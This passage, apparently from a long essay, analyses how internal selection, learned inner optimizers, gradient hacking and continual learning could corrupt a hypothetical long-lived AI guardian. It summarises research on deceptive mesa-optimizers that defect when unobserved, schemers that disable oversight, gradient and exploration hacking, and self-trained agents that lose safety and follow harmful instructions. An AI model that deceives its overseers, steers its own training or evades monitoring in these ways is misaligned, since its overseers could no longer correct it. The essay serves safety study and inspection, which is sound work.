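The lower limit is the noise threshold among the parts. The upper limit is the same threshold among the wholes, because selection between wholes can act only on a disadvantage to the whole, *r* × *s*, of at least 1/*N*(wholes). If there were a thousand rival guardians with a million parts each, and *r* were 1, parts with an advantage between one in a million and one in a thousand could persist. Below that range, chance would determine whether they persisted, and above it, guardians without such parts would displace those that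 had them.

The value of *r* depends on how much influence one part has. It might be about 1 if any part can veto a decision, and about one in a million if a million parts have equal votes. If other parts can fully replace the one that cheats, *r* might be close to zero, at least for a while. The theory implies that the parts with the most influence need the strictest policing, meaning mechanisms the whole uses to suppress parts that gain at its expense.

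The theory doesn't discuss an AI without rivals, but its condition can be applied to one. The guardian is the only one of its kind, so *N*(wholes) is 1 and the upper limit becomes 1/*r*, which would allow a part with *r* = 1 to double every round. Even this limit overstates the restraint, because selection between wholes requires at least two of them. If selfish parts spread through the guardian, it would protect people less well, but no better guardian would replace it, so only design and policing can restrain its parts.

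The designers could create rival guardians, but a few would not help much. With ten guardians and *r* equal to 1, parts with an advantage of up to 10 percent could still persist. Replacing whole guardians would also be slow. If the designers replaced the worst of the ten with a copy of the best once a decade, the parts would go through nearly 88,000 hourly rounds between replacements. That is about six times as many as a part with a 0.1 percent advantage needs to grow from one in a million parts to half of them.

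The theory also suggests that slightly selfish parts can be useful, because they supply variety for selection among later wholes. But this benefits a lineage of wholes, and the guardian has no lineage. The theory proposes that living things acquire policing because groups that exclude outsiders and suppress internal competition do better than other groups. The guardian could not acquire policing this way, so somebody would have to build it in or the guardian would have to devise it.

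Parts might still cooperate by returning favours. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* models individuals who can do this. The model produces very little cooperation with a single group of two. Adding groups increases cooperation, but the gains level off in line with the factor (*M* − 1)/*M*, where *M* is the number of groups. Large groups also favour cooperation in this model, so a million parts might learn to return favours even without rival wholes. This would not necessarily help the guardian, since two subagents could return favours by approving each other's inflated budgets.

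### When the assumptions fail

The times in the table assume a constant advantage, traits that copies keep, and parts that succeed or fail separately. None of these is likely to hold exactly for a thousand years.

A variant's advantage often changes as it spreads. Flattering reports may stop giving a module an advantage once every module writes them. The variant would then spread at the predicted speed while rare, and later stall. The advantage of alarmist forecasters could instead grow once they were common, if the scheduler began to treat the majority forecast as the standard for accuracy. The last accurate forecasters would then disappear sooner than the formula predicts. Some variants might do well only when common, so a single copy would always fail, but the variant would spread quickly if an accident produced many copies at once.

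If the advantage varies over time, the growth factors have to be multiplied, not averaged. A forecaster that gains 10 percent in the flood season and loses 10 percent in the dry season has an average advantage of zero, but it shrinks by 1 percent over the two rounds, because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. A change in the scheduler's rule could also turn an advantage into a handicap, and adding the table's times across such a change would give a meaningless total.

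Unstable traits slow the spread and can stop it. If a variant has a 1 percent advantage but 0.4 percent of its copies revert to the ordinary type in each round, it needs about 2,500 rounds to reach half of the population, instead of 1,390, and levels off at about 60 percent. If more than about 1 percent of the copies reverted, it would not spread at all. Errors in evaluation also weaken selection, as *Selection As Noisy Channel* notes. The *s* in the formulas should therefore be the advantage that remains after the scheduler's mistakes, and this may be much smaller than the advantage measured in a clean test.

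The assumption that parts are separate may be the hardest to repair. If the guardian always copies an alarmist forecaster together with an excellent map of the river, the forecaster will spread because of the map, and a test of the forecaster alone would miss this. If the guardian builds each new subagent from modules taken from several older ones, an advantage that depends on a particular combination of modules will disappear when the combination breaks up. Learned circuits are an even harder case because they overlap within a network and have no clear boundaries. An inspector may be unable to tell how many circuits there are or which gained from an update, and without that information the table can't be used to estimate how long a circuit would take to spread.

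## Inspecting search and planning for unplanned optimizers

The speed estimates apply to a favoured part that already exists and began as a slight variation on its neighbours. But a search can produce a very different part in one step. When the guardian doesn't know how to solve a problem directly, it can try a huge number of programs, strategies or predictive models and keep whichever scores best. The winner might itself be an optimizer, with an aim that matched the guardian's only in the cases used for scoring.

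Suppose the guardian needs a program to control the gates of a dam. It searches millions of programs for the one that would have let the least water into the streets during the floods of the past fifty years. The winner might be a fixed rule that opens the gates when the reservoir is 80 percent full. Or it might be a program that simulates thousands of gate sequences in each storm and picks the one that keeps the water lowest at the gauge under the town bridge. In fifty years of records, a low reading at the bridge always meant dry streets, so aiming for low readings scored as well as aiming for dry streets, as can also happen in training. But if engineers later dig a relief channel through a suburb upstream of the bridge, the program will find that it can lower the reading by flooding the suburb.

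### Can a search be made safe by its rules?

LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a 2003 message by Wei Dai. Arbital's encyclopedia-style page of the same name, probably from 2016, gives a fuller account. An optimization daemon is an optimizer with its own aim that arises, unplanned, inside a process under strong optimization. Arbital's main example is the human brain. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and in one case it produced a brain that could plan. At first, people's aims fitted well with leaving descendants. Then people began to share ideas, their abilities grew very quickly, and their aims no longer reliably matched reproduction.

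Arbital proposes that at least one of four conditions should hold wherever an AI applies optimization pressure:

1. The pressure is known to be too weak to create a daemon.
2. The search space is too limited to contain one.
3. The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating separate reasoners.
4. The AI creates only subagents that share all of its goals and safety properties, including its shutdown button.

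A search for the best alarm threshold meets the second condition because a number can't make plans, but the search for a dam program fails it because some programs can make plans.

Another approach would be to change what the search rewards. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked, in *Open question*, whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, and its size measures how much computation the solution takes. Christiano suspected that it can't. A daemon that predicts well only in order to survive has to work out that it should predict well, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict. He hoped the question would lead to better concepts, but he didn't offer it as a practical method, since almost all realistic training favours simple solutions rather than fast ones.

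His argument doesn't cover the dam program, which never reasons about whether to serve the guardian. It aims for low readings, which used to be enough to serve the guardian. The discussion below Christiano's post calls this an "upstream" daemon, because its aim brings about the result the search selected for. A "downstream" daemon has some unrelated aim and produces that result to survive. A small circuit might well contain an upstream daemon, since pursuing a convenient subgoal can take less computation than reasoning from the final goal. One commenter considers upstream daemons more likely but easier to handle, because tests in a wider range of situations can expose them. A simulated relief channel would expose the dam program. A downstream daemon would look for a chance to defect without its overseers noticing.

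### When inner search pays

A year later, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) tried to replace the word "daemon", which they thought was misleading and too suggestive of a person. Their definition of an optimizer adds that it must explicitly represent the objective it searches for. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. If a training process produces a network that runs such a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer. The term refers to the whole network, not a subagent inside it. The guardian, however, would install the winning dam program among a million other parts, where it would be a subagent.

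Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain when training would favour inner search. Suppose a program will face *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. The training process can apply *P* bits of optimization in total, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Producing a program that can do *x* bits of its own search in each situation costs *f*(*x*) bits. The remaining bits go into tuning the program's responses in advance, and they have to cover all *N* situations. Training therefore favours the *x* that maximizes

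(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

For example, if *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*², the best program for ten kinds of flood does only 5 bits of search per flood and relies on nearly 1,000 bits of advance tuning. With 100 kinds, it combines 50 bits of search with 75 bits of tuning, for a total of 125, compared with 100 for a program without search. With 200 kinds, it relies entirely on search and has twice the total of a program without it. The choice of *f* is arbitrary, and by the paper's own account the model makes many questionable assumptions, but the general pattern is plausible. A few rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, while the best chess and Go programs of 2019 searched at every move. A guardian that has to handle unfamiliar epidemics for a thousand years would face a very large *N*.

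A preference for short programs could also produce an optimizer, even if the training data contained only a single long maze, because a general maze solver can be shorter than a list of every turn. Memory makes an optimizer more likely too, since a program that can store intermediate results can search for longer. On the other hand, training that improves a program in small steps may never reach an optimizer if a partly formed one is useless. A limit on running time also discourages inner search, but in any optimizer that does arise, it favours substitute aims that are quick to evaluate. The paper gives the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than feeling pain.

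In September 2019 Evan Hubinger returned to Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* and argued that selecting for fast solutions does not rule out deception. Suppose that for some family of tasks, the fastest method is to train a model on each task's data and then run it. If engineers combine these tasks into one, the smallest circuit for the combined task will contain a training procedure. That procedure need not favor small circuits. If it produces a deceptive model on any of the tasks, the smallest circuit will behave deceptively on that task.

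A commenter objected to the premise, arguing that people train models because they don't know how to write the solution down, but that a circuit with good heuristics already built in would be faster than one that had to learn them. Hubinger replied that a stored list of answers grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure doesn't. He added that a general method such as gradient descent would be hard to beat at finding the lowest points of a large enough set of bowl-shaped functions. Neither proved whether the fastest solution to a realistic task would learn. A later commenter on Christiano's post found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing, but hoped that a system could take the same precautions in its inner searches as its designers took in theirs. The guardian would therefore have to apply a time limit not only to candidate programs but also to the results of any search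 those programs run.

### Searches inside a running system

During training, engineers can watch the process and stop it. A superintelligence that searches for programs is in the engineers' position with respect to its own searches, and it would run them very often. Suppose it runs a thousand a day, and one in a hundred million returns an optimizer with a harmful aim. In a thousand years it would run 365 million searches and could expect to get three or four such optimizers. If the engineers ran ten million trial searches before launch, they would have only about a one in ten chance of seeing even one.

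A single bad search result isn't internal selection, but it becomes a candidate if the scheduler can copy it. An optimizer might spread unusually fast because it does better than fixed rules on every recorded flood.

A superintelligence might not be fooled by the results of its own searches. Jessica Taylor examined this possibility in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017). Her example is an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It could think about rockets, or simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. Their rocket might reach Neptune and then release robots that serve the aliens. Taylor argues that if the agent can learn every relevant fact the simulated aliens know, it can ignore their advice and choose the best design itself.

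She also built a case in which the agent can't do this. A hash function turns any string of text into a scrambled code that is very hard to reverse. In her model, a design is a string of bits that succeeds only if its code begins with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if its own first bit is a one. The aliens know one successful design of each kind and hand over the treacherous one. The agent can easily check that the design succeeds, but it would need about 10³⁰ guesses to find an honest alternative. Since it cares more about success than about avoiding treachery, it uses the aliens' design. The case is artificial, but the guardian's searches would resemble it in one respect, because people and machines use search mainly for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

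Later that month, in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, Taylor concluded that even very efficient agents would have daemons and spend part of their resources controlling them. She worried that this overhead might compound. If subagents had their own subagents, ten levels deep, and precautions at each level multiplied the total resources needed by 1.1, the system would need 2.6 times the resources. A commenter thought that a well-built mind might not develop daemons, and pointed out that the brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover. This is a good reason to doubt that daemons are inevitable, since much efficient processing may consist of heuristics with no inner search. It is less reassuring about the dam program, which came from a deliberate search among programs able to plan.

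### Patterns that an imperfect search keeps

The dam program is a single result with its own aim. John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) describes a process that doesn't need any one result to have an aim. He compares a search that can detect only the local slope to a ball rolling down a hilly surface. If two ridges push the ball in different directions, it follows the one that steers it more effectively. Over a long enough journey, the ball ends up among ridges that are good at steering it, and it may eventually roll along a walled channel that hardly descends.

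Wentworth gives several real examples. Chemical reactions tend to lower a system's free energy, but energy barriers slow many of them. Some early chemicals happened to raise or lower these barriers in ways that produced more of the same chemicals, and this feedback loop led to life. His genetic example is meiotic drive, which can spread a gene even when this harms the species. In a company trying to maximize profit, managers choose actions that make them look good. Some of those actions change how the company evaluates managers, so looking good has less and less to do with profit.

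A planner inside the guardian could develop a loop like the managers' loop. Suppose it improves its evacuation plan one change at a time, and one accidental change gives the shelter department the job of proposing later changes. The department is unlikely to propose giving that job to anyone else, so that change survives, and the plan gradually fills up with shelters.

Readers asked how these patterns differ from a local optimum, a place where every small change makes the score worse even though better solutions exist elsewhere. Searches often get stuck in one without containing a second optimizer. One reader suspected that the self-promoting rules in the discovery program Eurisko were only a local optimum. Wentworth answered that the difference is the competition between ridges. This competition matters only if a ridge that steers the ball now tends to keep steering it later, and he thought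 a surface of unrelated bumps would not produce demons. His requirement closely resembles Lewontin's condition of heredity, with successive stretches of the path in place of parents and offspring.

Another reader objected that a self-reinforcing loop isn't an optimizer. That is correct by the definition Hubinger and colleagues use, because the loop doesn't represent an objective. Alarmist forecasters aren't optimizers either, but they can still change the guardian's effective goal.

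A third objection is that the process could do lasting harm only where its effects can't be undone. A search that runs offline can return to a checkpoint, restart at random or run many copies, so a bad pattern may waste computing time without trapping the search permanently. An agent acting in the world can lose resources that it never gets back. The guardian could easily repeat an overnight search for a dam program. If it had spent two centuries building shelters, it could restore an old version of the plan, but the shelters would still be there and people would have come to depend on them.

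### The toy model and the dispute over it

*Tessellating Hills* (2020) tests Wentworth's idea with gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the steepest downhill direction. The height of the surface, called the loss, is

*L*(*x*) = −*x*₀ + *ε* × Σ *x*ⱼ × splotchⱼ(*x*), summed over *j* = 1 to 16.

The first term makes the loss fall as *x*₀ rises. Each of the 16 side coordinates controls the height of its own repeating pattern of hills, or "splotch", which combines five random waves and depends on all 17 coordinates. The constant *ε* is only 0.0025, and every coordinate starts at zero, so the patterns have no height at first. A pattern gets taller as the search moves along its coordinate. If its ridges happen to push the search further along that coordinate, the pattern strengthens itself. Each step combines a downhill move of fixed length with noise of about the same average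 length in a random direction.

The published run had three phases. For about 2,500 steps, *x*₀ rose steadily while the side coordinates wandered. From then until about step 4,000, a combination of patterns reinforced itself and grew much larger, driven by the steep slope along *x*₀. After that, the search was stuck in a local valley, though it could have kept descending forever if the side coordinates had stayed at zero.

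Valleys that trap a search are usually rarer when the search can move in more directions, so one reader asked about much larger versions of the model. Another reader reran it with 1,000 side coordinates for 10,000 steps, and the search again seemed to be heading for a minimum. This was a single run with untuned settings, so it is weak evidence that the effect holds in larger versions.

A more serious dispute began when someone reproduced the behaviour with only one side coordinate. That leaves only one pattern, so competition between patterns can't explain the trap. The model's author was worried at first, then tried other random seeds and found one that produced no trap, which seemed to leave room for selection. The critic replied that this seed was a special case, because its ridges lay at the exact angle where they couldn't divert the search sideways. The critic's simpler explanation was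 that the search gets caught on the first slanted ridge it meets.

The result with one coordinate favours the simpler explanation, at least for that version. Showing selection in the larger version would require running it many times and checking whether the winning patterns are those that reinforce themselves most strongly or just those the search found first. Even a clear result would be weak evidence of how common the process is. The author calls the model "pretty contrived", and another reader pointed out that the self-strengthening effect was built in. The model does show that a simple search can run well for thousands of steps before a pattern it has strengthened stops it.

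### Learned search in real models

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Researchers have since found learned planning in a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network's designers didn't give it a planner or a model of the game.

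Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, established this in three steps. First, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from the network's internal activity where it would later push each box. Second, they watched plans form during play. Chains of intended pushes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network rerouted them when a path was blocked. Finally, they altered the plans inside the network, which changed its behavior. The plans emerged during training at the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

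Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of a similar network. Of its 96 channels, 59 store planned moves. Erasing what those channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the network's success rate by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent. The team concluded that agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

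The network's aim differed slightly from the one its training rewarded. Training slightly penalized every move, but the channels that store plans don't record how long a path is. The network usually prefers short routes anyway, because a plan that starts from both ends joins up sooner when the route is short. This difference is harmless, but it should worry an inspector, who could search the network for a stored preference for short routes and find nothing. The difference also makes the classification less certain, because Hubinger and colleagues require an explicitly represented objective, and Taufeeque and colleagues say only that the channels have similarities to one. In any case, the network can't pursue anything outside Sokoban.

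*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) provides related evidence, extending an earlier finding of learned look-ahead in chess to longer plans and alternative moves.

In language models, the evidence is more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied unspoken planning in five Qwen-3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They count a word as planned only if the model's internal representation of it causes the model to produce the word later and shapes the words leading up to it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model reliably continued with "an" rather than "a", because it already represented "accountant". Suppressing that representation made "an" less likely. When the models wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, they often chose the rhyme in advance but rarely built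 the line towards it. Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, did build the line towards its rhyme.

This stricter test is useful because a probe can find information that a network never uses. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict its future output even though the model isn't planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also separates plans that researchers can decode from plans that affect what the model writes. These experiments show that training can produce inner planning that nobody programmed, but none of them found a network pursuing a harmful aim. The Qwen models are also small, so their short-range planning is weak evidence about the largest models.

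### Signs to look for

An assessor of the guardian could start by listing every search it runs and asking whether any of the candidates could plan. If a search only adjusts a few numbers, the assessor can stop inspecting it. Otherwise, a simple sign of planning is that the winning candidate does better with more time. The Sokoban network solved 4.7 percent more puzzles when researchers showed it the opening position ten times before it moved, whereas a fixed rule would gain nothing. The assessor should also ask whether the winner can store information between runs or start searches of its own.

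If the winning program does seem to plan, the methods used on the Sokoban network can help to show what it is planning for. The assessor would look for a plan in the program's internal activity, watch it change, and then edit it to see whether the program's behaviour changes to match. The assessor would then run test cases that separate the intended aim from likely substitutes, such as a simulated town with a relief channel upstream of the gauge. These cases would catch the dam program, but they might miss an optimizer that recognized the test and behaved well until it was over.

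A feedback loop leaves different traces, because there may be no single program to examine. Progress on the stated score slows while something else in the solution keeps growing, as the side coordinates did in *Tessellating Hills*. The assessor could return to a checkpoint from before the slowdown and rerun the search many times with different random choices. If the runs stall in unrelated places, the cause is probably an ordinary local optimum. If the same kind of clause or module keeps taking over, and it also influences which changes the search tries next, selection is more likely.

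## Inspecting learning that continues after deployment

A model that learns on the job keeps changing, whereas a search stops once it returns a program. The guardian would almost certainly need continual learning, or learning while in use, because no training set from its first year could cover a thousand years of new diseases and rebuilt cities. Suppose its engineers let it update a shared decision model every hour, using the result of its latest decision. In this case, the parts that could evolve are the learned circuits inside the model.

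In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its connections to make rewarded actions more likely. This strengthens the circuits that produced those actions, so they are active more often, including when the next reward comes. The simplest learning rules reinforce an action that precedes a reward whether or not it caused the reward, so a circuit can gain influence just by being active at the right time.

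### How early luck locks in

Suppose that whenever a river rises, the guardian either opens the shelters or sends boats, and that both actions always earn a reward of 1. The model keeps a score for each action, *h*₁ for shelters and *h*₂ for boats, and opens the shelters with probability

*p* = e^*h*₁ / (e^*h*₁ + e^*h*₂).

This is a softmax policy. After each choice, a standard learning rule raises the score of the chosen action by

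learning rate × reward × (1 − the chosen action's probability)

and lowers the other score by the same amount. With equal scores and a learning rate of 0.1, opening the shelters once raises their score by 0.05 and lowers the score for boats by 0.05. The probability of sheltering goes from 0.500 to 0.525. Sending boats would have taken it to 0.475 instead. The two choices are equally likely, so the expected change is zero.

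The policy still drifts away from even odds. The gap between the scores follows a random walk with an expected change of zero, but the walk slows down near the extremes because the model rarely tries the neglected action. On average, it takes about 600 choices for the probability of either action to reach 90 percent, and about 6,000 to reach 99 percent. With one choice an hour, that is 25 days and roughly eight months. When the probability of sheltering is 99 percent, the guardian sends boats once in a hundred decisions, and doing so lowers that probability only to 98.8 percent. The lock-in is never permanent, but because of early luck the guardian could spend years choosing the same action almost every time.

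Many practical systems subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward before updating. In this example both actions earn the average, so a correct baseline would stop the walk. Real rewards vary around their average, so some of the walk would remain.

Something similar happens to language models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. When the task was new to the model, its language drifted further than it did when the model trained on written examples. Identical copies of a model trained on the same task drifted in different directions. This is consistent with a random walk but doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same.

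### An action that brings about its own rewards

Lock-in that happens by chance is as likely to favour boats as shelters. An action can gain a more systematic advantage if it also affects which situations the model meets next.

Suppose that after the guardian opens the shelters, its next decision is about a town where everyone is already in a shelter. Keeping people there earns 1, and sending boats to empty houses earns 0. After it sends boats, its next decision is about an ordinary flood warning, where both actions earn 1 as before. The model uses the same two scores in both situations.

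In an ordinary warning, the expected change is still zero at even odds. In a sheltered town, the model has an even chance of choosing shelters again, which raises their probability to 0.525, and an even chance of sending boats, which earns nothing and leaves the probability at 0.5. The expected result is 0.5125. Nothing offsets this gain, and the more often the guardian opens shelters, the more sheltered towns it faces. If every update equalled its expected value, the probability of sheltering would rise from 50 to 90 percent in about 90 choices, or less than four days.

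Yet always opening the shelters and always sending boats would earn the same reward. The learning rule pushes the model towards shelters because it credits each choice only with the reward that follows immediately. If it credited each choice with all the later rewards that choice led to, it would push in neither direction when the model was equally likely to choose either action, because the zero rewards in sheltered towns would count against the orders that filled the shelters. Keeping separate scores for the two situations would also prevent the problem, since a preference learned in sheltered towns would no longer affect how the model responds to ordinary warnings. An inspector could therefore check whether each action the model learns changes what it will learn from next, and whether the same circuit handles both situations.

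### From reinforced circuits to motives

A real network has far more than two scores. Shard theory, an informal theory in alignment research, proposes that reinforcement builds values out of many circuits. A "shard" is a group of circuits that influences behaviour in the kinds of situation where reward strengthened it. The guardian might develop one shard that favours shelters when rivers rise and another that favours keeping hospitals open during epidemics. Neither shard has to represent the guardian's overall goal. The guardian's behaviour in an unfamiliar emergency would depend on which shards became active and how strong they were. If a shard also leads the guardian into situations where that shard will be active and rewarded, it grows stronger in the same way as the shelter action.

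Training might also divide a network into partly independent circuits for other reasons. When there is little time to act, it helps to prepare two plans in parallel and choose between them once a missing fact is known. If the demands of flood control and disease control change separately, separate circuits let training adjust one without damaging the other. A network that predicts how rival groups of people behave might build a small model of each group and then begin to use those models in its own decisions. These are conjectures, and they explain why a network would have parts, not why the parts would compete. Eyes and ears, for example, are separate but don't compete. Circuits compete when one gains influence at another's expense, just as one action in a softmax policy can become more probable only if others become less probable.

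According to the behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, a pattern of thought is more likely to control an AI after training if its actions during training cause training to keep it. A follow-up by one of the two, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that could succeed. "Fitness-seekers" want influence, or something close to it such as reward, for its own sake. "Schemers" want influence as a means to some other long-term goal. "Kludges" are collections of habits that happened to score well, such as flattering the user. In the ideal case, all three do whatever training most rewards, so they behave identically during training. They may behave very differently afterwards. For example, a schemer could try to disable oversight, while a kludge could keep flattering people.

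The follow-up says that the original model omitted the effect of an AI reflecting on its own aims, which might be the main source of AI motives. It also predicts that motives will change during deployment, particularly once AIs have better memory, continual learning and communication between copies. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise warns against assuming that an AI's motives at the start of deployment will last.

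The guardian's training never ends. A pattern in it only has to survive until the next hourly update, and the pattern's actions help determine what that update contains. This makes the behavioural selection model more relevant to the guardian than to a model with fixed weights, but also harder to apply, because the causes of selection keep changing.

### Could a model steer its own training?

None of the circuits described so far has needed information about the learning rule. But a sufficiently capable model might understand how training changes it and act to influence the result. In a 2019 footnote, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a deceptive mesa-optimizer might make itself perform worse whenever its aim changed, so that training would preserve the aim.

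Later that year, *Gradient hacking* (Hubinger, 2019) set out the idea at more length. Gradient descent uses only the effects of small changes to the model's current settings. If every small change to the aim made performance much worse, training would adjust something else. Hubinger was most concerned about a case where engineers can do only one thorough inspection, at the end of training. A deceptive model that anticipated the inspection might steer its training so that the harmful behaviour became a habit, leaving no deceptive reasoning for the engineers to find. He proposed inspecting the model throughout training. The guardian's engineers would need inspections that use few enough resources to continue for a thousand years.

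Readers questioned whether such steering could last. A model that fails when its aim shifts too far needs a threshold, and gradient descent could keep moving the aim towards it until one step crossed it. Training would then remove the mechanism that makes the model fail. Updates might also weaken that mechanism earlier, as a side effect.

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo gave a more general definition in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022). Under this definition, a model gradient hacks if it knows something about its possible paths through training that the training algorithm doesn't use, and uses that knowledge to influence its medium-term path. Ngo later renamed this category "credit hacking". It includes exploration hacking, in which a model avoids an action it knows would earn reward so that training never reinforces the action. He now reserves "gradient hacking" for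 exploiting gradient descent itself. He doubts that a model could create new traps for gradient descent in the way Hubinger described, because dead ends are rare in large networks. But he thinks a model might steer its training temporarily, and that the effect could last long enough to matter.

Ngo also doubts that gradient hacking is a natural category. An obedient model might know that taking over a data centre would earn a high reward but never do it. By his definition this counts as gradient hacking, although the model is only acting on a goal it has already learned.

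These definitions all concern deliberate steering, but a circuit can also resist change passively. It may persist because updates barely reach it, or because so many other circuits depend on it that any change to it makes performance worse. Over many updates, the network will tend to keep such circuits and lose others. This could preserve a harmful aim even in a model that has no information about being in training, and an inspector who looked only for signs of planning would miss it.

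### The case that gradients leave nowhere to hide

Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay by Beren Millidge, argues that ideal gradient descent would probably destroy a gradient hacker before it could do much. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change to each connection in the network would affect the loss, then adjusts all the connections at once. If a hacker makes another circuit give wrong answers, the same update weakens the hacker's internal workings, garbles its inputs, cuts its outputs and makes the other circuit less sensitive to it.

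Millidge adds that a gradient hacker couldn't avoid being changed by being partly useful or by making its removal damaging. Each update moves in the direction that reduces loss fastest, so a circuit can't offset the harm it does with some good. The basic method also keeps no record of the past, so a circuit isn't protected by earlier successes or the prospect of later ones. And because each update is based only on the effects of infinitesimal changes to one connection at a time, a circuit can't prevent a change by making the model fail badly after it. Gradient descent would make the change and then repair the damage.

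Millidge's argument is strongest for a circuit that visibly raises the loss. Gradient descent does not select against a harmful circuit that lowers the loss or has no effect on it. Real training also departs from ideal gradient descent, because engineers cap very large updates and average updates over batches of examples, and because some regions of a network change very slowly or receive no gradient. Millidge thinks these departures might let harmful circuits persist, but that engineers could monitor most of the departures without understanding the circuits. He thinks averaging over batches is the hardest to check.

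The few attempts to construct a gradient hacker support him, though weakly. He bases his view partly on his own failure to build toy examples by hand. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long group discussion that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. In the comments on Hubinger's post, one reader reports an informal test in which a small model was supposed to resist having an error corrected, but ordinary retraining corrected it. The reader admits to not having tried very hard, and people's failures are only weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

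Millidge contrasts gradient descent with genetic algorithms, which keep any variant that scores well enough, so a variant can survive with a harmful part if its other parts make up for it. The guardian's scheduler selects forecasters in much the same way, so even a complete proof that circuits can't hack gradients wouldn't protect the scheduler's choices from manipulation.

The guardian also departs from Millidge's explicit assumption that training examples come independently from a fixed source the model can't affect. If the model's outputs influence its future data, they provide another way to steer its learning.

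Several of his points then weaken. Gradients still reach every connection, but they carry information only about the situations in the data. If the guardian never again leaves people in their homes during a flood, it collects no evidence that they would have been safe there, and no update penalises the circuit that opens the shelters. The steepest direction is likewise steepest only for the data that the guardian's behaviour produced. The point about memory weakens most. Each update may ignore the past, but the guardian's logs and shelters remain, so an action today can affect updates for years. Gradient descent doesn't look ahead, so it still doesn't respond to threats, but it also doesn't account for how an update will change tomorrow's data.

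### What happens when models train on their own work

The best evidence about models that generate their own training data comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which tested several systems before and after self-training. In one, called Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Every model that trained on its own data was less safe afterwards. The team also trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and measured every ten steps how often each responded safely to harmful requests. The rate of safe responses tended to fall throughout training, and no single step accounted for the decline.

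Another system, SEAgent, operates a computer and sets itself harder tasks based on its recent failures. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

These results show a gradual change in values that no outsider introduced, but they don't show that a circuit engineered or even exploited its own reinforcement. Inventing and solving coding problems gives a model no practice at refusing dangerous requests, and an unused ability may fade. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train a second model on the same amount of coding work written by people. If its safety fell just as fast, the self-generated data wouldn't be the cause.

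Ordinary forgetting is common. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) warns that each update risks eroding what earlier updates established. It describes a test in which training on a sequence of new tasks weakened general ability, instruction-following and safety. The order of training also matters. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a two-task experiment in which models lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before. The guardian will almost always face the worse order, because its designers do most of the safety training before launch and its work keeps supplying new tasks afterward.

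But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models generally kept the alignment they had reached by the end of their original training when they were given further harmless training. The paper tested one training set-up with multiple-choice questions, which is far from centuries of updates. Still, the result suggests that how well a value lasts depends on how it gets into a model as well as on how much training comes later.

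### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If the guardian trains new models on the output of old ones, an alarmist forecaster could also pass its alarmism on to them. Engineers might try to prevent this by removing every forecast from the training data and keeping only neutral material, such as lists of gauge numbers, but that may not be enough.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered what they call subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained a "student" model on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before, according to *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026). Violent tendencies passed between models in a similar way, although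 the training data never mentioned violence.

The early experiments suggested that teacher and student had to start from the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this requirement on small open models. They counted a transfer only when a student's preference was stronger than that of every control student. The control students were trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

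| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer doesn't require a shared origin, but a shared origin makes it far more common and usually much larger. Part of the signal is how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random draws that kept only those frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the preference, and OLMo students 5 to 36 percent.

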